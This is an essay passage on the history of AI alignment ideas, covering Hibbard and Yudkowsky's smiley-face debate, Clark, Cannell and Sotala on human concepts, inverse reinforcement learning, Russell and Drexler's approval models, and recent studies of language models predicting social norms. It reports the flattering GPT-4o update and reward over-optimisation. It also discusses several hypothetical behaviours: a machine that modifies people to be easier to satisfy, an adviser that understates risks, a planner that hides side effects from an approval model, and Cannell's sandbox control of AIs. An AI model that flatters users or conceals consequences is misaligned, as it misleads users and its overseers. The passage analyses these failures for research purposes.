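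The counting argument gives a much smaller number of examples once a network has learned from bulk data, as OpenAI's sentiment network had from unlabelled reviews. If each of its 4,096 units stood for one candidate concept, and each well-chosen example ruled out half of the candidates, log₂ 4096 = 12 examples would be enough to identify one concept. The real classifier combined many units and needed more examples than that, but its 232 labelled sentences were still far fewer than a machine with no bias would need by the same argument. So few were enough because the labels mostly had to pick out something the network already contained.

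Yudkowsky was right that labelled examples are not enough on their own, and Hibbard and Legg were right that a capable machine would overcome this difficulty. A current language model will answer no if asked whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a happy one. The Schiavo case is also much weaker now as an argument about data, because developers train language models on text that includes a great deal of argument about life support. Moral questions that nobody has yet written about are still a problem for models, as they are for people.

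This result counts against one strong statement in Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that the real problem of making AI friendly was communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". Language models have learned far more of those boundaries from data than a reader of that passage would expect. But Yudkowsky had never denied that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. The later debate over knowing and caring is partly about how to read this essay.

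A separate part of the objection holds even if a machine understands happiness very well. Training can still push the machine towards whatever its reward model scores too highly, as with the frozen grins. Researchers call this over-optimising the reward model. A mild case reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in the company's tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that such a system may look fine during development. In his scenario, though,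 the machine is too powerful to correct by the time the fault appears, whereas OpenAI could replace the model within days.

Hibbard eventually gave up the design for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he still rejected the smiley-face argument, but wrote that his machine would increase its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. This failure does not require a mistaken concept of happiness, since the recogniser could be correct that the altered people were satisfied with their lives. Hibbard credited the general point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on ideal agents and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Yudkowsky had raised a simpler version in May 2003, when he said a drug would satisfy the machine.

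## Arguments that learning machines would think in human concepts, 2010 to 2015

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether people could teach a machine one concept, happiness, by labelling examples of it. Between 2010 and 2015, a few writers forecast more broadly that a capable learning machine would learn most human concepts whether or not anyone set out to teach them. One reason they gave was that the machine would have to learn from the record of human life, because no other source of general knowledge is as large. The other was that it would learn much as a brain does.

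If human data are enough to teach a machine human concepts, a powerful program that reads the web will pick them up no matter how little it resembles a brain. But if the way of learning matters more, engineers have to copy something about how people learn, because a machine built differently could read the same web and form very strange concepts.

Both arguments contradicted a common view that AI would be alien, which Yudkowsky had defended by counting possible minds. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is good reason to distrust claims about every possible mind, but it doesn't show which minds people will build or what those minds will learn from.

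### Clark's argument from the data

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. The philosopher Andy Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, replied with an argument in four steps:

1. A machine needs broad knowledge to have general intelligence. One that studies only astronomical objects or protein folding will remain a specialist.

2. The largest available store of general facts about the world is the electronic record of human life, which people leave on Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter.

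3. A learning machine makes sense of this record by finding latent variables, which are hidden factors that account for many patterns at once.

4. Human experience and human interests produced the record, so the machine's model of the world will have much in common with ours. More data will make it less alien.

A small example shows why a learner would look for latent variables. Suppose a shop knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer, such as whether they bought nappies, ordered something at four in the morning or cancelled a holiday. Storing the probability of every combination takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. A learner can instead assume one hidden fact about each customer, z, which is either true or false:

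P(x₁, …, x₂₀) = Σ P(z) P(x₁ | z) … P(x₂₀ | z)

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the 20 facts, and the sum covers both values of z. The model needs only 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 numbers. If the best fit makes z true mostly of people with new babies, the learner has found something close to the concept "new parent" without being given a label. It might also find a factor with no ordinary name that groups new parents with people nursing a sick relative, since both sleep badly and cancel holidays. Photographs or messages would help it separate the two groups, which fits Clark's claim that more data makes a machine less alien.

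Clark thought that machines might even learn to apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as people do. Legg had made a similar point in 2008, noting that people express moral views all the time. Clark also argued that a machine with general intelligence could hardly avoid learning from those views.

Clark also denied that a machine would need a human-like body to understand the world as people do. People learn about the world by sitting, standing and jumping, but a machine could draw on both its own, different contact with the world and a rich record of people's contact with it. He compared such a machine to a person with different physical abilities, and said it might come to appreciate football as much as anyone. He admitted that emotion and motivation might depend on the body, for example on gut feelings and the physical response to danger, but replied that these too have left traces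 in the record.

Clark called his view "tentative and at least a little playful", and said he might be wrong. He also thought the machines could differ from us by seeing humanity less as individuals and more as one complicated system, because they would see how influence spreads through huge numbers of people.

Developers later did what the first two steps of the argument describe. In 2017 OpenAI's sentiment network learned about approval from Amazon reviews, and later language models learned from a large part of the public web. Clark identified the data more accurately than Hibbard or Legg had, and he expected deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to extract the concepts. He did not specify the training task, so his forecast did not include predicting the next word.

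Clark's remarks on safety are weaker. He suspected that such machines might still turn on people, but in "all-too-familiar" ways, and he hoped people could prevent this by giving the machines due respect and freedom. This assumes that the machines would want respect and freedom, but a machine can have the concept of freedom without wanting to be free. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users, for example, had a familiar fault that treating the model with more respect would not have fixed.

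### Cannell's argument from the brain

Jacob Cannell, who wrote about AI and neuroscience on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed building machines that think like people. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010) describes a design loosely based on the human brain. Engineers would raise a community of these machines in a virtual world, where the machines would believe they were human. Cannell argued that they would be friendly to people because they thought like people, and that they would not try to escape because they would not know an outside world existed. The operators could pause the world, rewind it and listen to a machine's inner monologue. Cannell expected this to be possible between about 2020 and 2030.

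In the discussion under the post, Cannell argued that intelligence depends on language and culture. He described the human brain as an enlarged ape brain with perhaps one new ability, attaching sounds to objects and ideas. If wolves had raised Einstein, he would have had the same brain but none of the knowledge that made him Einstein. A machine with a brain-like design would therefore need a human upbringing too.

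Cannell set out the theory behind this in a June 2015 essay. He defended the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that people learn all their important mental skills, and that they are born with the means of learning, a system of rewards, a rough plan of the brain and a few simple circuits. He contrasted this with the evolved modularity hypothesis, which was popular in evolutionary psychology and holds that much of the mind consists of inborn, specialised mechanisms.

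Cannell's most striking evidence was a 2000 study in which researchers rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. He also cited blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans showed that they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

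A rough calculation supports part of this view. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, which hold at most six billion bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so the genome can't specify each one. General rules of growth and learning must produce most of the detail.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. They pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces. They also noted that calves can walk within minutes of birth, and that parrots are much better at language tasks than cats, although cats have larger brains. Cannell replied that a region's position explains much of its job, since the visual cortex is where signals from the eyes arrive, and that damage to hardware also destroys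 any software on it. These are reasonable answers about the cortex, but they don't explain why calves can walk so soon or why parrots do better than cats at language tasks.

Cannell concluded that AI would probably have minds like ours by default, because engineers would build it from similar learning methods and train it on similar data. He put great weight on the data, writing that a general learner trained on images becomes a visual system and one trained on Atari games becomes a small game-playing system. He estimated that 99.999% of an adult mind is a product of culture. If that is right, the brain-like design supplies little more than the ability to learn, and his argument is much closer to Clark's than it first appears.

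In another discussion that year, Cannell expected a machine to have something like a childhood first, with people teaching and correcting it. He thought that once it had reached roughly the level of a child, it could teach itself by reading the internet. Developers of language models reversed this order, training the models on text first and adding human correction afterwards.

### Sotala on how people form concepts

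The researcher Kaj Sotala asked how engineers could deliberately make a machine's concepts match ours. He outlined an approach in a paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics, and his post *My new paper* gives the abstract. An AI may need to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define rigorously. Sotala reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If a machine used similar rules and mechanisms, it might learn similar concepts without being given definitions. One reader compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it, and Sotala agreed that this was basically his idea.

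The abstract also listed several difficulties. Human thought depends on having a human body, some of our concepts may be leftovers from evolution, and people form concepts with other people. Testing the method would also require comparing the machine's concepts with human ones. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, described a project to pursue the idea, with a recommended grant of $20,000. Sotala planned to apply deep learning to what he called moral concepts, the concepts in which people state their values.

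Sotala (2015) gave his fullest argument in *Concept Safety*, a series of LessWrong posts. He suggested that for a given task and kind of data, there may be one best way to organise the data, so a machine and a brain might arrive at similar concepts even if they learned in different ways. His main evidence was the word vectors described earlier, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". Nobody had programmed gender into the networks, but a network that has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne" does better if it represents gender.

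In another experiment, researchers trained word vectors for English and Mandarin and forced the vectors of some known translations to lie close together. Other pairs with the same meaning, which the researchers had not matched, also ended up close together. The two sets of vectors apparently had similar shapes, so matching a few pairs was enough to line up many others.

In the other experiment, researchers trained a network to place photographs among the word vectors, so that a photograph of a dog went near "dog". When they gave it photographs of a kind of object that was not in its training data, such as cats, it placed them roughly near "cat". A group at Stanford trained its network on only eight kinds of object, and a group at Google used 1,000.

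Sotala anticipated the objection that these networks grouped things as people do because they had learned from human language, and that a machine that learned on its own might not. He called this a fair criticism and claimed only that the results were mildly suggestive. The objection is in effect Clark's argument. Sotala's best evidence in 2015 that learning machines would share human concepts came from machines that had learned from human text, using methods that he said made no attempt to imitate the brain.

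In the discussion of Sotala's post, Cannell went further and argued that any given data and goal must have one best organisation, apart from equivalent encodings. Sotala answered that a machine's concepts would match ours in general only if the best organisation for a computer were also the best for living cells, and if the brain came close to it. He thought the first condition was probably untrue if taken literally, and he doubted the second for recent skills such as abstract mathematics, where evolution has had little time to work. Cannell replied to the first doubt with an example from vision. The first stage of the brain's visual system detects edges at various angles, and networks trained on natural photographs develop very similar detectors.

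### What happens when a concept meets something new

A commenter with the username orthonormal thought that Sotala's post missed the hard part. A machine could correctly classify every kind of suffering that people now understand and still misjudge cases that nobody can yet imagine, such as those involving new technology or new ways of manipulating minds. A machine looking for the best available action might also be especially likely to pick one of these cases.

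Sotala took up the problem in later posts, using the example of land ownership. Before aeroplanes, hardly anyone needed to know how far upwards a landowner's rights extended. When the question arose, the old concept didn't contain the answer, so courts and legislators settled it by asking what the concept was for. A plane high overhead does the owner no harm, and flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below. Sotala hoped that a machine could extend its concepts in the same way, by judging new possibilities by the values it already had.

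This led him to a theory about why creatures have concepts. He argued that a concept groups together situations in which similar actions bring similar rewards. He cited a network that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games for points. In Space Invaders, the network represented two screens similarly if they were likely to lead to similar numbers of points, even when they looked quite different.

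The theory makes his forecast harder to defend. If rewards shape concepts, a machine whose goals differ from people's will group things differently. People, for example, distinguish food from poison because they eat. The hope that old values can guide the growth of new concepts also depends on the machine starting with roughly the right values.

### Trying to infer values from behaviour

Cannell thought that a machine could work out human values from what people do. The method, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from their actions by assuming that they act to get it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to develop training on human feedback, doubted this in the discussion of Sotala's post. He said he had seen no meaningful progress on what he called the "very easy" version of the problem, which is to work out which outcomes are good and which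 are bad, given unlimited time and exact knowledge of what a person would do in every possible situation.

Cannell replied that with enough computing power it could be done in about 100 lines of mathematics. To make the disagreement clearer, he wrote down a simple model of a person who chooses well:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is everything the person has observed so far, a is a possible action, and s′ is what they might have observed by the next moment. P is the probability of s′, and R is how much the person wants it. V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on, and γ again makes later rewards count slightly less. The person picks the action with the highest Q. The machine is given only the actions and searches for a P and an R that would explain them.

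The trouble is that people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth means to phone her mother every Sunday but forgets about once a month. A good explanation would give her a strong wish to phone and an unreliable memory. That requires a detailed theory of how her memory fails, and Christiano expected such a theory to be about as complicated as the brain itself. He pointed out a much cheaper explanation:

R(s′) = 1 if the last action in s′ is what this person would do, and 0 otherwise

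This explains everything Ruth does, including forgetting to phone her mother on some Sundays, but it doesn't capture what she wants. A powerful machine that adopted this R as its goal would also skip those calls.

After writing out the equations, Cannell conceded that they did not properly separate a person's wants from their picture of the world. He suggested teaching the machine about the world first, then limiting its model of a person to something the size of a brain, and adding more of the brain's known structure as needed. He came to suspect that carrying out the method in full would require engineers to work out how the brain operates. Christiano preferred to predict how a person would answer if asked whether things seemed to be going well. His approach is much closer than Cannell's to how developers later trained language models on people's judgments.

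The exchange is about whether a machine can represent human values in a usable form, and it shows that predicting people perfectly is not enough. Neither man mentioned one advantage of written data, that people explain themselves. Ruth's behaviour alone doesn't show whether she wanted to phone, but the next morning she wrote, "I'm so sorry, I completely forgot". A current language model can tell from such a message that she didn't mean to neglect her mother. Human writing is full of apologies, regrets and excuses that separate what people wanted from what they did. This gives a machine much more than a list of actions, but it isn't a complete answer to Christiano, because people are often wrong about their own motives.

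### Values that may depend on inborn drives

Sotala's post quoted a worry from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on how to control an AI that only answers questions. They wrote that children usually draw the right general lessons from praise and blame, but have the same genetic design as the adults who teach them. Learning to share, for instance, may depend partly on an inborn readiness to return favours. A machine without that readiness might learn something else from the same praise and blame.

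A critic of Cannell made this point with the example of sociopaths, who have human brains and grow up among people, often in ordinary families, but don't come to care about others as most people do. If a small difference at birth can have this effect, a human upbringing can't guarantee human values in a machine that differs from us far more.

Sociopaths are the strongest objection to both arguments, because they have nearly the same data and way of learning as everyone else. They threaten the part of the forecast about concern for others rather than the part about concepts, since someone can know exactly what would hurt a friend and how guilt affects other people, and use that knowledge to take advantage of them without caring about them.

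The genome calculation doesn't help Cannell here. It makes a detailed inborn list of moral rules unlikely, but an inborn drive that changes how a child learns may take very little information to specify. Cannell accepted that some inborn reward system was necessary, but answered that engineers could learn how the human one works and copy it, and could test many designs in virtual worlds and keep only the kindest. This is a reasonable research programme, but pursuing it means giving up the hope that human values would come by default with a human education.

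Clark's reply, that bodily feelings leave traces in the record, is a good account of how a machine could learn human concepts. A language model that has never been hungry can learn about hunger from what millions of people have written about its effect on their behaviour. Anthropic's researchers have found representations of emotion concepts inside a model that has no body. The traces can teach a machine what fear does to people without making it afraid. Whether the machine then acts well is a separate question, and it remains open because some current models misbehave.

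When a commenter objected that the AI would understand what its makers meant but not care, Sotala replied that shared concepts were only part of a strategy, and that the machine's goals would have to be stated in terms of those concepts. He described his contribution as "hacking at the edges" of the problem.

### Comparing human and machine concepts

Sotala also proposed borrowing a method from neuroscience to check whether a machine had learned human concepts. Researchers scan the brains of people looking at apples and bananas, and train a program to tell from the scan which fruit a person is seeing. They then scan people who are touching the fruit. If the program can still tell apples from bananas, seeing and touching a banana must produce something in common in the brain.

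In one such study from 2011, Shinkareva and colleagues showed 12 people the names and line drawings of tools and dwellings. For each person, they trained a program on brain scans of the other 11 reading the words, then tested it on scans of that person looking at the drawings. The program reliably told tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12. People with similar backgrounds seem to represent these concepts in partly similar ways, though the match between people is far from perfect.

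Sotala suggested lining up a person's brain activity for many concepts with a machine's internal activity for the same concepts, as others had lined up English with Mandarin, and checking whether "cat" in one mapped to "cat" in the other. Researchers could also train the machine to make the match closer. Cannell suggested connecting the machine's internal states to a network that put them into words, so that people could read its thoughts in a log.

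Ten years later, Du and colleagues (2025) carried out a large comparison in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They used a test that psychologists give to people. The model gets three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a rabbit, and picks the odd one out. The researchers used 1,854 natural objects and collected 4.7 million answers from language models, including one that also takes images. They then gave each object a list of 66 numbers, chosen to predict the answers. In this kind of analysis, the probability that object k is the odd one out is

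exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

where xᵢ is the list for object i, and xᵢ · xⱼ is large when two objects score highly on the same numbers. The hammer and the saw would both score highly on any number that stood for being a tool.

The objects fell into groups much like the ones people form, and the researchers could say what many of the 66 numbers stood for. The lists also corresponded to patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places, a comparison close to the one Sotala had proposed. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' concepts shared much of the basic structure of people's concepts but were not identical to them. However, the study used objects that can be photographed, and a model that groups tools correctly may still understand fairness differently from people.

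Shani and colleagues (2025) found a clearer mismatch in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They compared the models' word vectors with results from well-known psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. Most people, for example, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The comparison covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' broad categories matched people's much better than chance, but the models captured the finer judgments of typicality poorly.

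They also compared how economical the categories were, using a score of the form

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about the item, distortion is how much the items within a category differ from one another, and β sets how much those differences count. Putting every animal in one category keeps complexity low but raises distortion by grouping robins with sharks. The models scored better than people on this measure. Shani and colleagues suggested that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that look wasteful by this measure but help them deal with varied situations.

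That result counts against the idea that every good learner will approach the same best organisation of concepts. If people depart from the most economical categories for good reasons, a machine that compresses better may end up with categories less like ours. But word vectors are a poor test of fine distinctions, because a word's vector, taken without context, has to cover every use of the word. A model can do poorly on this measure and still explain correctly why a penguin is an unusual bird.

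### Shared data or similar learning

These studies don't cleanly separate the two explanations, because language models learn from human data and also resemble brains, at least in learning by adjusting many connections. Separating the explanations would require varying the data while keeping the learner the same, then varying the learner while keeping the data the same.

The Atari network is a rough test of the first kind. It was a general learner of the sort Cannell meant, and it played at human level or better on 29 of 49 games, but it learned from screens and scores. One reader of Sotala's post doubted that it had any concept of a ship, a shield or a bullet, or that it could have coped if the ship had fired downwards. A capable learner without human data seems to form concepts that suit the narrow environment it was trained in.

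Language models are a test of the second kind, since they learn from human data but very differently from a child. They have no childhood or body, and Llama 3.2 1B learned from up to nine trillion word fragments, which would take a person more than 50,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. The network that produced the word vectors was even simpler. Yet these systems group words and objects in broadly human ways, as Clark's argument would lead one to expect. That is hard to explain if a machine has to learn like a person to form human concepts.

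Human data are not enough without a good learner. The programs that won the early Hutter Prizes had Wikipedia text to learn from but were still only file compressors. Clark assumed a powerful learner, which was a lot to assume in 2015.

The evidence favours the view that a machine acquires human concepts by learning from the same data as people, if it is powerful enough to find the patterns in them. It gives much less support to Cannell's and Sotala's view that the learner should resemble a person, though they may still be right about values. If people care about one another partly because of how they are built, engineers will have to produce that care in a machine by some means other than training it on the written record, even though the record can describe it in full.

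## Russell and Drexler on learning human approval from everything written, 2015 to 2019

A machine could use the written record to work out what people would object to, even if that record can't make it care about them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested this in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He said that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of information about what people do and about attitudes to it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) turned the idea into a proposal for approval models, which are systems that predict what people would approve or disapprove of.

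This forecast is easier to test than those of Clark, Cannell and Sotala, because researchers can ask a few hundred people whether it is all right to read in church and compare their answers with a machine's prediction. They have no such direct way to check whether a machine has learned the human concept of fairness.

### Russell's reading machines

In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said machines could not yet read with understanding. He expected them to learn how, and very soon afterwards to have read everything people have ever written. He said most of this writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it."

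Stories describe what people do and how others judge it. If a man in a novel sells his late father's medals to pay a gambling debt and his sister stops speaking to him, her silence is a judgment on the sale. Hibbard's machine needed people to supply such judgments by looking happy or unhappy in front of a camera, but writers have already supplied millions of them for their own reasons.

Reading was an aid to a larger plan, which Russell set out in June 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. A machine's only purpose would be to realise human values. It would start out uncertain what those values were, and it would learn about them by observing people's choices, using inverse reinforcement learning. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40%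 chance that the plan will cost her 10 points. If she can recognise a bad plan and stop it, the machine's two options are worth:

Go ahead regardless: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by letting a person decide. But a machine with no idea what people want would have to ask about everything, and it could avoid many of those questions by reading what people have written. Russell's favourite example was a household robot that has hungry children to feed and an empty fridge, and cooks the cat. A robot that had read a few children's books would know, without asking, that people would object to this.

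Russell also took up the problem Christiano had raised, that people's actions don't always reflect what they want. His example was Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer in 2016. Lee made a losing move even though he didn't want to lose. Any newspaper report of the match makes this as obvious as Ruth's apology to her mother did.

After the talk, Russell acknowledged that books are biased evidence because they are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. He expected a well-designed machine to allow for this, but thought it would be harder to weigh the preferences of many different people against one another.

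Russell gave no date for machines that read with understanding, but he was definite that they would come. He had also written in Scientific American that algorithms able to understand written and filmed material would be much easier to design than superintelligent machines. The order of events supports him, since ChatGPT appeared five and a half years after the talk, before any superintelligent machine.

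### Drexler's approval models

Drexler devoted only a few of his report's roughly 200 pages to approval models, but he was more specific than Russell about the data. He listed news, tweets, history, fiction, science fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, films, legal codes, court records, moral philosophy and security camera footage. He wrote that together this material reflects millions of person-years of real and imagined actions and of people's responses to them.

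The variety of written material is useful. Advice columns contain explicit verdicts on ordinary quarrels, and court records include the reasons for a verdict. Science fiction contains reactions to things that have never happened, such as copying a person's mind, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that old examples can't settle new kinds of case.

Drexler proposed a public game to find the gaps that remained, in which people would try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases. A player might describe a nurse who tells a dying man that his son is on the way, knowing that the son has refused to come. If the system predicted that people would condemn the nurse, and most people didn't, the case would become new training data. This would focus human effort on the cases the system got wrong. Developers of language models later hired people to attack their systems in a similar way, though usually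 to provoke harmful answers rather than to find wrong predictions of approval.

The finished model would supply common-sense defaults to other AI systems. Suppose a company asks an AI system to make its night deliveries cheaper, but nobody thinks to tell it that lorries must not block a hospital's ambulance entrance or wake a street at three in the morning. Drexler thought that explicit rules and instructions would never cover all such cases. An approval model could cover the gaps with priors, which are assumptions that a system makes until it has evidence against them. If the street had only warehouses, the company could override the default about noise.

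He connected this with two earlier proposals. Stuart Armstrong had suggested building AI systems that avoid having significant unintended effects. Such a system needs to know which effects people regard as significant, and it could infer this from a model of approval. For example, people care if a lorry blocks an entrance, but not that it stirs the air or leaves tyre marks. Paul Christiano had suggested machines that choose actions their overseer would approve of. A general approval model would help such a machine extend a few specific approvals to situations the overseer had never considered.

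Drexler expected a machine to predict what people would care about more reliably than whether they would approve. It might be unable to predict whether villagers would want wind turbines on the hill above them, but still predict with confidence that they would have strong views. In such cases it would ask them. Russell's machine also consults people because it is uncertain, but Drexler's has a way to choose which questions are worth their time.

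### Approving of an event and predicting it

An approval model can be right about everything people value and still pass a disastrous plan. Drexler pointed out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. The difference shows up in a formula for how likely people are to approve of a plan's results:

P(approval | plan) = Σ P(approval | outcome) × P(outcome | plan)

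The sum covers all the possible outcomes. An approval model supplies the first factor, and some other system has to supply the second.

Suppose a lakeside town asks an AI system to get rid of its mosquitoes, and the town rejects any plan with a predicted approval below 80%. One plan is to drain the marsh into the river, which the planning system predicts will flood 12 houses. The approval model gives the flooding a 2% chance of approval, so the town rejects the plan.

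Another plan is to stock the lake with a foreign fish that eats mosquito larvae. The planning system predicts fewer mosquitoes and no other effect. The approval model gives that outcome 95%, and the plan passes. But the fish also eat the eggs of the perch that many families catch for food, and within three years the perch are gone. Suppose the true chance of this was 60%, and the approval model would have given the loss of the perch 5%. The right figure for the plan was then

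0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

which is far below the town's limit. The approval model made no mistake here. It would have condemned the loss of the perch if anyone had asked, but nobody had foreseen it.

Drexler accepted this limit but thought approval models could still be effective against misguided or perverse plans, whose intended results are bad. Yudkowsky had described failures of this kind. Covering the galaxy in molecular smiley faces would be the intended result of such a plan, so an approval model that receives an honest description of the plan will reject it.

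The word "honest" matters a great deal, because a planning system that gains by getting its plans approved has a reason to leave out the perch. Drexler considered a closely related problem with AI advisers. An adviser that developers train to produce good results will also learn to get its advice accepted, for instance by understating the risks. Its score is in effect

P(client follows the advice) × E[value | client follows the advice]

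and it can raise this score by raising the first factor. Drexler proposed scoring only the second factor, so that persuading the client would gain the adviser nothing. But he warned that competition between companies might favour appealing advice anyway, and that advice designed for maximum appeal is often harmful. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a good example of this six years later.

Drexler also admitted that people disagree, and that they approve and disapprove of one another's preferences. A model would have to represent both a man's wish to keep a python in his flat and his neighbours' opinion of people who keep pythons. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car, but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, such as redesigning a country's pensions. A good model would still rule out perverse solutions, such as saving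 money by shortening pensioners' lives, but it wouldn't settle what younger people owe older people.

Drexler forecast that machines could represent human approval in a usable form, and he left it to engineers to make other systems act on that representation. He did not expect understanding to make a machine good. He wrote that the same broad knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to pursue profit without constraint.

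### How well language models predict people's judgments

Language models are now good at predicting how appropriate people find everyday behaviour, at least in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They collected about 40 ratings of each scenario from a group of 555 people in the United States, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

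GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, missed the average human rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario. All 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the average than GPT-4.5's estimates. Three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came closer than at least 96% of the participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers like the participants' ratings.

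The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict the group's opinion while the participants gave their own. A participant with unusual but sincere views about chewing gum was therefore counted as inaccurate. But predicting the group's opinion is what Drexler had in mind for an approval model.

GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, whereas people rated it at 6.43, probably because many of them were thinking of hymn books and scripture. It rated kissing at the cinema at 7.41, compared with 4.57 from people, and all three newer models also rated it too highly. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books may often show romance in cinemas but rarely show how it annoys the people sitting behind. If so, training on fiction and sitcoms can teach models some norms wrongly, though it also helps them learn others.

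Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings. On average, the models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones.

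The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about which behaviors. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and real averages across societies, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and about 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the real averages. The mean correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write openly about differences over these, and badly on everyday acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped only a little.

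When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Russell had warned that books give a biased picture of humanity and hoped that a machine would correct for the bias, but these models mostly haven't. An approval model with this fault would give a bus company in Algiers defaults better suited to Ohio.

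Language causes a similar problem with moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models and found that their moral judgments changed with the language of the question. The models were generally most accurate in English, even when they were compared with the judgments of Chinese speakers.

Drexler wanted models to predict disagreement as well as approval, and they are weak at this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on the Moral Machine, a large online study of whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Larger models mostly favour the same options as the majority of people, but they are nearly certain where people are divided. If 65% of people would save the younger of two pedestrians and a model does so every time, it matches the majority but fails to predict that 35% would choose differently.

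Models can also give the right verdict for reasons people would not give. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models judged the character of whistleblowers much as people did, but attributed more public-spirited and less hostile motives to them than people did. This difference matters if another system relies on the model when the verdict depends on motive.

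*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reported a more basic failure, which appeared when researchers changed the wording of familiar cases. The models agreed well with people on 30 established moral scenarios. But people think campaigning to free rightly convicted prisoners is much less moral than campaigning to free wrongly convicted ones, and the models rated both about equally moral. These were older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current leading model would be unlikely to miss the difference between "rightly" and "wrongly". The result is still a good argument for Drexler's game, since a player trying to fool the system would soon think of changing that one word.

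Some errors may come from what people choose to write about. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asked models how bystanders react when someone breaks a norm, and the models predicted too much intervention. People are more likely to write about a man who shouts at a queue-jumper than about the bystanders who say nothing. Russell's joke about other people getting upset may describe both the data and this bias.

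Nearly all of the sources Drexler listed contain reactions to what people do, but the model has to predict reactions to what machines do, a gap he did not discuss. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested whether people judge the two differently, using a game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Participants considered the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but overall they rated the language model's splits as less appropriate. A machine that learned only from stories about people would therefore somewhat overestimate how much approval its own actions would get.

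### Language models as judges in training

Developers soon used a model's judgments to train other models, as well as to supply defaults. Drexler had noted that a learned model of one observer's approval could teach a machine difficult tasks, citing a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people still made the judgments.

In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced many of those people with a language model. The company wrote 16 short principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. The training then had two stages:

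1. A model answered requests designed to bring out harmful replies. It criticised its own answer in the light of one of the principles and wrote a better one, and the developers trained it on the improved answers.

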